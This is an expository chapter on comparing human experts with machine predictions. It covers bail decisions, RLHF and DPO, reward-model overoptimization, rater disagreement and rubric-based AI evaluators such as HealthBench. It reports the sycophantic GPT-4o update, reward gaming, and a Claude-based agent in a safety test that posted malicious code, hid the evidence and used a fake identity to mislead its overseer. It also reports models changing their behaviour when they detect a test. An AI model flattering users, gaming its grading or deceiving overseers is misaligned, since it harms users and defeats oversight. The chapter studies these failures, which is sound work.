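*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to compare experts with a machine under these difficulties. It examines bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants should wait for trial in jail or at home. The decision depends on predicting what a defendant would do if released, which makes it a natural task for machine learning.

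Researchers can see only what released defendants did, which creates the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge jails a man because of how he behaves in the courtroom, which the records don't mention. An algorithm that estimates his risk from released defendants with similar records might underestimate it, making the judge look too strict. Banks have the same problem with payments they refuse. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) treats it as the core problem in testing AI on decisions that only people have made so far.

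Another difficulty is omitted payoffs, which arise when a judge cares about outcomes the algorithm does not predict. If the algorithm predicts only whether defendants will return to court, it can beat the judges on that measure while releasing people the judges consider violent.

Researchers can avoid one part of the payoff problem by holding the number of people in jail constant. If an algorithm jails as many defendants as the judges do and crime falls, anyone who cares only about crime and jail will prefer the result, however they weigh one against the other. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the bail study, puts the potential gain at up to 25% less crime with no more detention, or over 40% less detention with no more crime.

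These numbers are large, but they don't show that the judges were mistaken by their own standards. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, examines what researchers have to assume before they can draw that conclusion. A 2022 version of the paper lists the assumptions behind the comparison in the bail study: that judges' payoffs don't depend on the defendant's characteristics, that all judges have the same payoffs, and that private information doesn't differ from judge to judge. If judges go easier on young defendants because they think jail does them more harm, an algorithm could reduce crime by jailing more of them. This would look like better prediction in the statistics, but the algorithm would be overriding the judges' concern about that harm.

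### Telling a mistake from a preference

Rambachan shows that without further assumptions, no set of decisions can reveal a mistaken prediction. If every characteristic of a defendant may affect the judge's payoffs, or if the jailed defendants might have done anything once released, then some combination of payoffs and private information justifies whatever the judge did. Researchers therefore have to assume that some characteristics affect the risk but not the payoffs, and to set limits on what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

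New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random, which helps bound how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss their court date. Anywhere from none to all of the other ten might also have missed it, so between 18 and 28 of the 100 would miss court if all were released. The strict judge releases 60, and 9 miss court. Because the two groups are similar, between 9 and 19 of the strict judge's 40 jailed defendants would have missed court, or 22.5% to 47.5%.

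Now suppose the strict judge also sees a second group, who differ from the first only in having missed court before. The judge releases some of them, and 55% of those miss court. If a history of missing court affects only the risk, the judge has made a mistake. Jailing more of the second group and fewer of the first would be better whatever the judge thinks of jail and missed court dates. In general, among defendants who are alike in everything that affects payoffs, the rule is

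highest rate of missed court dates in any released group ≤ lowest upper limit for any jailed group

A judge who breaks this rule makes what Rambachan calls systematic prediction mistakes. If a judge follows the rule, the same numbers give a range for the payoffs. If only 30% of the released members of the second group had missed court, the judge's cutoff would lie between 30% and 47.5%, so the judge would consider a missed court date between 1.1 and 2.3 times as bad as needlessly jailing someone.

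But the range is right only if the judge's beliefs are right. The test detects only people who put cases in the wrong order, so it would miss the fraud analyst who multiplies all odds by 3.9. Exaggerating every risk in the same proportion doesn't change the order of the cases.

The 2022 version estimates from 2008 to 2013 data that at least 20% of New York judges made systematic mistakes about which defendants would miss court. These judges tended to underreact, treating predictably risky and predictably safe defendants as more alike than they were. A model of the judges, built like Goldberg's models of clinicians, would repeat this error. Rambachan finds that automating only the decisions where such mistakes occur produces gains, but the effect of replacing the judges entirely depends on the payoffs one assumes.

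### Evidence beyond past decisions

Besides studying old records, firms can change the incentives, though not every change is informative. Suppose the bank tells its analyst that a missed fraud now costs twice as much. An analyst with accurate beliefs and a 9 to 1 cost ratio would lower the cutoff from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 18, or about 5%. The analyst who multiplies the odds by 3.9 and has a cost ratio of 7 to 3 would do the same, so this change would not distinguish between them.

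The bank learns more if it replaces the payoffs. It could give the analyst old payments whose outcomes it knows, and pay a dollar for each correct answer. Either mistake then loses the analyst a dollar, so an accurate analyst should refuse payments above a 50% risk, while the one who exaggerates the risk will start refusing them at about 21%. This works only if the analyst can ignore how unpleasant it usually is to miss a fraud.

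The bank can also ask for the analyst's beliefs before each decision. An answer of 10% or 30% would distinguish between the first two explanations in the table. To encourage honest answers, some of the experiments that Mu and colleagues reanalyze use a method that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. In one version, the analyst states a probability and a computer draws a random number from 0 to 100. If the number is higher than the stated probability, the analyst gets a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of a prize. Otherwise, the analyst wins the prize if the payment is fraudulent. Someone who believes 30% but says 10% might end up with a 20% ticket instead of a bet they think has a 30% chance of winning, so answering honestly gives them the best chance of the prize. But the procedure is complicated, and Mu and colleagues note that it made the experiments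 harder for participants.

People can also state their payoffs directly, as Zurcher did when Rust let him choose between cost curves. The bank could ask how many honest customers the analyst would turn away to stop one fraud. An answer of nine would support the first explanation, and two or three would support the second. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

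Ludwig and colleagues suggest helping people to reconsider. They treat a choice as the sum of an error and the choice the person would have made after careful thought with all the information available at the time. Economists who infer preferences from behavior assume that the error is close to zero, and recommendation systems rely on it averaging out. Neither assumption holds when people make the same mistake repeatedly.

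One of their examples is a New York court summons. In one analysis, 47% of the people who received the form failed to appear. Some of them had not understood where or when to go. When researchers redesigned the form to make the time and place easy to find, missed appearances fell by 7 percentage points. So we can't infer from a missed appearance alone that the person didn't mind the consequences much.

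Ludwig and colleagues call the carefully considered choice a "reflective equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. To test whether people have reached it, the researchers propose giving a small random sample new information, suggestions or ways of framing the decision. People who have reached it should rarely change their minds. The bank could show its analyst that only 10% of the payments at the cutoff are fraudulent. If the analyst then moves the cutoff to 30%, the original cutoff reflected a mistaken belief. If the analyst keeps it at 10%, a cost ratio of 9 to 1 becomes more plausible. Because of selective labels, the bank would have to let some suspicious payments through or check them with customers to learn the true figure.

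The authors propose this test but did not try it, and they call it imperfect. An analyst too stubborn to believe the new figure would also pass.

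## Learning from human ratings and comparisons

AI developers can show people two outputs and ask which is better, instead of inferring payoffs from past behavior. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with these comparisons.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the method practical in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They point out that imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning both need demonstrations, and nobody can demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a very inhuman shape should move. But people can still recognize good movement, such as a good backflip, when they see it.

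Reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of practice, so having a person score everything the program does would be too expensive. The researchers instead trained a reward model to do the scoring. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds each and chose the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers asked for comparisons because they were just as useful as numerical scores and, in some tasks, easier for people to give.

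The program practiced while people compared clips of its recent behavior and their answers updated the reward model. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. Fifteen minutes to five hours of their time was enough for most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games, and about an hour was enough to teach the program a backflip.

Comparisons also avoid a difficulty with inferring payoffs from behavior. To interpret Harold Zurcher's decisions about bus engines, Rust had to model how Zurcher planned ahead. A rater only evaluates what is on the screen, so nobody has to model the rater's plans. Raters can still misjudge what they see, and the reward model will learn their mistakes.

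### Turning comparisons into scores

The reward model gives each output a score r. Christiano and colleagues connect the scores to people's answers with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The same formula applied to the drivers choosing between a toll road and a free road, and chess ratings work in much the same way.

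Training adjusts the scores to reduce the log loss, as it does for a fraud detector. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater prefers A and 1.31 if the rater prefers B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, so a careless click on an obvious case distorts the scores less.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also predict a 73% preference, so the comparisons can't show whether both outputs are good or both are terrible.

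### InstructGPT

Researchers at OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model in Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.
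3. The model answered another 31,000 prompts and learned by reinforcement to get higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that came out of the first step.

Raters preferred the replies of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The model got worse at some standard language tests, but mixing the original kind of training text into the third step reversed most of the decline.

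InstructGPT also hedged a lot, and the researchers suspect this was because they had told raters to reward humility. For example, when someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories.

### Staying near the starting point

The penalty in the third step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Write π₀ for the model before this step and π for the model after it. Training looks for the π that maximizes

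average reward − λ × KL(π, π₀)

where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. Gans gives the standard solution to this problem. Each reply's new probability is

old probability × exp(reward / λ), scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

Suppose a model has two equally likely replies with rewards of 1 and 0, and λ is 0.5. The better reply gets a weight of exp(2) ≈ 7.4 and the other a weight of 1, so their probabilities become 88% and 12%. Always giving the better reply would earn a reward of 1, or 0.65 after the penalty. The 88–12 mixture earns an average reward of 0.88, or 0.72 after the penalty.

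The old probability matters too. If the better reply had started at 1%, the same training would raise it to only about 7%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model without a separate reward model. They rearranged the solution above so that a reply's reward equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant that is the same for all replies to a prompt. The constant cancels when we subtract one reply's reward from another's, so a developer can put the two probability ratios into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons. With λ = 0.5, a 73% preference between two replies that were equally likely before training again leads to probabilities of 88% and 12%. The original DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, while in online DPO the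 developer repeatedly collects comparisons of the current model's replies.

### Stable and changing objectives

Gans advises training fraud detectors without weights and applying the costs afterward. He treats RLHF, like weighting, as a way to build preferences into a system early. He proves that RLHF never makes the average result worse, whatever the value of λ, if the reward model measures quality correctly and the objective stays the same. Training moves probability toward better replies, which helps anyone who values quality.

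Training a model on a fixed weighting of objectives makes it harder to adapt when the weights change. Suppose a bank's chatbot has two equally likely replies to a question about investments. One scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for caution, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.9. The bank trains with weights of 70% on helpfulness and 30% on caution, so the replies have rewards of 0.78 and 0.62. With λ = 0.02, the trained chatbot gives the helpful reply more than 99.9% of the time. If a regulator then makes the bank reverse the weights, the helpful reply's reward falls to 0.62 and the cautious reply's rises to 0.78. The bank would need about two samples on average to get the cautious reply from the original model, but about 3,000 from the trained one.

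Gans compares RLHF with an ideal system that knows the current weights and can pick the best of all possible replies. He acknowledges that generating and comparing many replies is often impractical in real systems, in which case it makes sense to do that work once, during training. His theorem also assumes the prompt stays fixed. A chatbot that has learned to follow an instruction to be more cautious should lose less when the bank changes its priorities.

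### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model learns from limited data, so it makes mistakes. Gans represents its score as a mixture of true quality and some irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward. In his example, a model has three possible replies:

| Reply | Probability before training | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
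| Bad but appealing | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward model looks useful, because it correctly prefers the good reply to the mediocre one and the bad reply is rare. Gans shows that average quality falls from 0.743 toward 0.4 as λ approaches zero. His formula also gives the values in between:

| λ | Share of bad replies | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
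| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The reward rises all the way down the table, but quality rises and then falls. Researchers call this decline overoptimization. A developer who watches only the reward would not notice it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same pattern in language models. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its answers, optimized against those, and checked the results with the gold model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in the gold score followed

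- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α describes the early improvement, and β describes how quickly errors in the reward model reduce it. Under the first formula, the gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after testing up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

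Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, so it could prevent the decline but did not raise the best score the model could reach. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

DPO has no separate reward model but is still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Quality still declined after correcting for the methods' tendency to favor long replies.

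The evidence is mixed on whether larger language models overoptimize more. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes and found little difference. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites this result and two others. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter model. In the other, more capable systems often exploited badly specified rewards more.

### How far to optimize, and with which judge

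By 2026, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, researchers had reached a consensus that developers should set a limit on KL divergence in advance. Aouad and colleagues ask how this limit should depend on the amount of data. For M comparisons and a limit of K, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K)

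Optimizing against a reward model resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of a million draws is better than the best of a thousand, but not by much, so the limit K should grow only with the logarithm of M. Setting K lower wastes some of the data, and setting it higher risks overoptimization.

They tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The square root of log M grows by only about 40% over that range, while the number of comparisons grows 500-fold. The formula fitted well for reward models of three sizes, including when a third of the comparisons were wrong. But it hasn't been tested on real human preferences, and the researchers selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model instead of training a new one. The result suggests that a firm with a lot of comparisons will gain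 little from buying more of the same kind.

Comparisons collected during training may be more useful than older ones. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that collecting feedback during training kept the program from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows overoptimization, but helps less each time.

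A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test can also be a poor guide to how well it trains other models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models used as reward models, which give their verdicts in words. Some reasoned before answering, and others answered immediately. At every size, the ones that reasoned agreed more often with a gold model about which of two human-written stories was better. But the reward models that answered immediately trained better story-writing models in seven of eight matched settings.

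One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 on a scale like the one used for chess players, then fell to 501 as training continued. The writer trained by the matching judge without reasoning peaked at 961. Reasoning may not explain the difference, because the researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. The gold model also agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of story pairs, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, a developer would be wise to choose a judge by testing the models it trains.

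### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A well-known failure of human feedback occurred in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

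The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says this signal is often useful, but the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 3 points higher. If user ratings make up 10% of the reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If user ratings make up 30%, the flattering reply wins by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

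Before the launch, some testers said that the model seemed slightly off, but users in trials liked it and OpenAI went ahead, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Those trials were a weak check because they also measured what users liked at the time. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan may feel differently after losing money on it.

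OpenAI withdrew the update and promised to change its training to discourage sycophancy and to add more safeguards for honesty. It also acknowledged that it hadn't given enough attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, it said this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

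### When raters disagree

Even careful raters often disagree. The contractors who rated replies for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted 69.6% of the new contractors' choices, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from. So a reward model could predict a rater's choice almost as well as another rater could, and many of its errors probably came from disagreement between people. Most comparisons had only one rater, so no one could tell from the data which cases were controversial.

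Giving each reply a single score means treating disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Suppose 60% of a bank's customers slightly prefer a chatbot that jokes about overdrafts, while the other 40% are in debt and find the jokes humiliating. If the jokes are worth 1 point to each customer in the first group and −10 to each in the second, they do harm on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4). But if everyone chooses the reply they prefer, the joking reply wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it log(60/40) ≈ 0.41 higher. If the two replies were equally likely at first, training with λ = 0.1 makes the chatbot joke 98% of the time.

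Comparisons can reveal some information about the intensity of preferences if people with weak preferences answer less consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, customers who prefer the joking reply by 1 point choose it only 73% of the time, while those who hate it almost never do. The joking reply then wins 44% of comparisons, and the bank gets the right answer. But consistency can't rise above 100%, so it can't fully reflect a very strong preference. If 70% of customers mildly prefer the joking reply, it wins 51% of comparisons even though its average value is −2.3.

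Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, the reward model in effect ranks outputs by the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for how often it beats the others. Raters who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences. As a remedy, they propose models that predict a range of scores for each output. A wide range indicates disagreement, and a cautious developer can avoid outputs that might score very badly with some people. In their experiments, this caution made chatbots harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

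*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, 2025) examines how bad the problem can get and what to do about it. It assumes that each user's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry formula, and studies the ratio of the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve to what RLHF or DPO achieves. In the worst case, this ratio grows exponentially with how decisively people choose, and for some ways of selecting the comparisons it has no limit. A method that looks for a model whose replies would beat any rival's at least half the time has a much better worst case. These results describe worst cases, so they don't show how much satisfaction existing chatbots lose.

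*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, instead learns a separate reward function for each group of raters and trains the model to serve the worst-off group. That would protect the customers in debt, but it can also let a small group with unusual tastes decide what everyone gets. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a reply affects most, or training models that can adapt to different groups. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also wrote that a single default personality can't suit 500 million people. Someone still has to choose between these remedies, because each gives more weight to different people's preferences.

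### Asking for facts or for judgments

The wording of the question also affects what a model learns. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues showed people online comments and photographs of clothes, meals and dogs that might break a rule such as a dress code. One group answered factual questions about the features the rule prohibits. The other group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it.

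People who answered the factual questions described more items in ways that implied a violation than people who judged whether the items broke the rule. In principle, the answers should match, because an item breaks the rule if it has a prohibited feature. The gap ranged from 8% for clothes to 20% for dogs. As a result, models trained on the factual answers wrongly predicted violations more often than models trained on people's judgments about the rule.

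The researchers did not test why this happens. Perhaps people excuse minor or borderline cases when they know they are accusing someone of breaking a rule. Similarly, a bank that asks its analysts whether payments look unusual, then refuses every payment they mark, might refuse some that the analysts would have allowed.

The obvious remedy is to ask raters the question that the model will have to answer. But the reasons for a decision are easier to see when raters answer the factual questions separately. Separating the experts' facts from the policymakers' values helped settle the Denver bullet dispute. A firm could collect both kinds of answers for a sample of cases and look at where they differ. It would then have to decide whether the extra leniency is an inconsistency to remove or part of the judgment it wants the model to learn.

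### Models that game their grading

By late 2026, developers were combining human comparisons with other rewards, including ratings from AI models, but optimizing for a score remained a problem. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports their warning that RLHF is a temporary fix, because it rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

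Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge, then hid the evidence from the person who maintained the project. It also created a second identity that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. This looks more like the CoastRunners boat than the flattering chatbot, since the agent was trying to complete a task and people were in its way. The example shows that a system can produce evidence meant to mislead the people checking its work, which would make their ratings less reliable, but it doesn't show that human ratings caused the behavior.

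In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports that Christiano also said models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to want. If so, collecting more comparisons won't be enough, because raters would be comparing behavior that the model shows only when it detects a test.

Developers can try to fix the flaws that models exploit and build graders that are harder to fool. According to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects this to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligent AI under control.

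## AI models that apply written criteria

Human ratings are expensive to collect, and raters seldom have to explain why they prefer one answer to another. Developers can instead write criteria for a good answer and have an AI model, known as an AI evaluator, check each answer against them. They can use its scores to train another model, approve or reject work, or decide which cases to send to a person.

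Anthropic researchers introduced an early version, called Constitutional AI, in December 2022. They wrote a short list of principles, and a language model criticized and rewrote its own replies to follow them. In a second stage, a model used the principles to compare pairs of replies, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices instead of human comparisons for harmlessness. People still compared replies for helpfulness.

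Developers have since published much longer statements of principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by who gave them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on explaining the reasons behind its principles. Applying principles this general requires a lot of judgment from the model, so someone evaluating an answer about chest pain usually has to write criteria for that question.

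### Rubrics as training rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns a rubric into a training reward by calculating the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the evaluator decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is the criterion's weight. A math problem with a known answer is the special case with only one criterion.

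The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes two uses for such rewards. They allow reinforcement learning on tasks without a checkable answer, and they can penalize bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In one study it covers, training on both checkable answers and rubric scores worked better than training on either alone. Rubrics now exist for many kinds of professional work, and writing them has become a paid job for experts. *PRBench* (2025) has more than 19,000 criteria for about 1,100 tasks in finance and law.

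### A small rubric that goes wrong

Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot that the bank's fraud team has just phoned and told them to move their savings to a "safe account", and asks how to raise their transfer limit. The call is a common scam. The bank grades all answers about transfer limits with the same rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A explains the setting | Answer B only warns about the scam |
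|---|---|---|---|
| Explains where to change the limit | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives the maximum and how long the change takes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mentions the identity check | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Is polite and easy to follow | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Asks for the customer's PIN | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 12 | | 12 | 2 |

The evaluator applies every criterion correctly, yet it gives 100% to Answer A, which helps the customer send their savings to a thief, and 17% to Answer B.

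If the bank adds 10 points for warning about the scam, both answers get 12 out of 22. Answer B scores higher only if the warning is worth more than 10 points, because in a weighted sum enough minor strengths can make up for a critical omission. Even then, an answer that gives the warning and then explains how to raise the limit would get full marks. The bank might do better to make some criteria pass-or-fail, so that points on other criteria can't make up for failing them.

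### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well language models answer health questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries to develop the benchmark's 5,000 conversations. The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, for a total of 48,562 different criteria. They weighted each criterion from −10 to 10 points by how much they thought it mattered, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. Nobody estimated the weights from patient outcomes. A model's score on a conversation is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

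Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" cover recurring situations, such as emergencies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and grades whether the answer meets that criterion.

To check the grading, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one consensus criterion, and usually two physicians judged each case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

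The physicians judged criteria "met" 77% of the time, so an evaluator that always answered "met" would agree with them that often. HealthBench therefore uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the evaluator's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of met criteria that it identifies, and the score for "not met" is calculated the same way. An evaluator that always answers "met" scores 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is about 0.44.

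GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which OpenAI's researchers described as roughly how well physicians agree with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. In later tests, other evaluators scored either higher or lower than physicians. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on the full set, compared with 0.672 for physicians judged against their colleagues. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, AI evaluators scored between 0.667 and 0.674 on a sample of 52 English conversations, compared with 0.728 for physicians.

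These figures cover only the consensus criteria, a small part of the benchmark. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria for specific conversations but stricter on the consensus criteria, so good agreement on one kind doesn't guarantee good agreement on the other.

Scores for single answers are also very uncertain, even when physicians do the grading. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians who graded the same answer with the same rubric gave it total scores that differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of this noise when comparing two models, but a clinic can't average this way when it uses the score to decide whether to send a single answer to a patient.

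Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why physicians disagreed. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Questions with missing context or ambiguous wording had more than twice the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers could therefore start making grades more reliable by writing more complete test questions, though this would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

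### Errors that nobody wrote a criterion for

An evaluator that agrees perfectly with physicians on every criterion can still miss a dangerous answer, as the transfer-limit rubric did. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in medicine. They took AI answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, and had a second model, which did not see the rubric, insert one error into each answer. The errors came from a list of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. The researchers then graded the original and altered answers separately.

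The two versions often got the same score. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of answers and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact to check. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5. With a set of very specific rubrics, the result was 0.792 on the hardest pairs, but it fell to 0.662 when the researchers removed the criteria about specific facts. Without those criteria, 39% of the pairs tied, up from 3.6%. Specific rubrics also narrowed the gap between strong and weak evaluators, because they supplied facts, such as the right dose, that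 a weak evaluator might lack.

The writer of a rubric can't list every false statement an answer might contain. Farrow and colleagues added criteria aimed at the types of error they had inserted, and separately had a system check answers against outside sources. Both methods caught some of the missed errors but also flagged some of the original answers. A physician reading the whole answer might notice an absurd dose without being asked about doses, but separate criteria based on the physician's judgment can miss it.

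Training on rubric scores could make this worse, because errors the rubric doesn't cover don't lower a model's score. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which optimizing for a rubric made answers more complete but less factual.

### Order, length and favoritism

AI evaluators can also be swayed by things unrelated to quality. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed evaluators the same two answers in both orders. GPT-4, the most consistent, gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. The researchers also padded answers by adding reworded copies of their list items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 and Claude rated their own answers more favorably than human raters did, though the researchers thought they had too little data to call this favoritism.

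Newer models still show these biases to some extent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers, and all nine favored the first answer although the prompt told them not to. *ProfBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for chemistry, physics, consulting and finance, proposes ways to reduce evaluators' bias toward particular companies' models.

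The effect of order is easy to remove. A firm can run every comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, or it can grade each answer separately against a rubric. The effect of length is harder to remove, because a long answer has more chances to meet a rubric's positive criteria and some of the extra length may be useful.

### Why nine evaluators can be worth two

When Goldberg averaged the ratings of 29 clinicians, accuracy improved because their random errors canceled out. Firms hope to get the same benefit from a panel of AI evaluators, but the size of the benefit depends on how much the evaluators' mistakes differ.

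Record each evaluator's error on a case as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let v be the variance of these errors and φ the average correlation between two evaluators' errors. If the evaluators are about equally accurate, the average error of a panel of k evaluators has a variance of

(v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ]

With n independent evaluators, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent evaluators that would be as informative as the panel:

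n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

If φ is 0, nine evaluators are worth nine. If φ is 1, they always fail together and are worth one.

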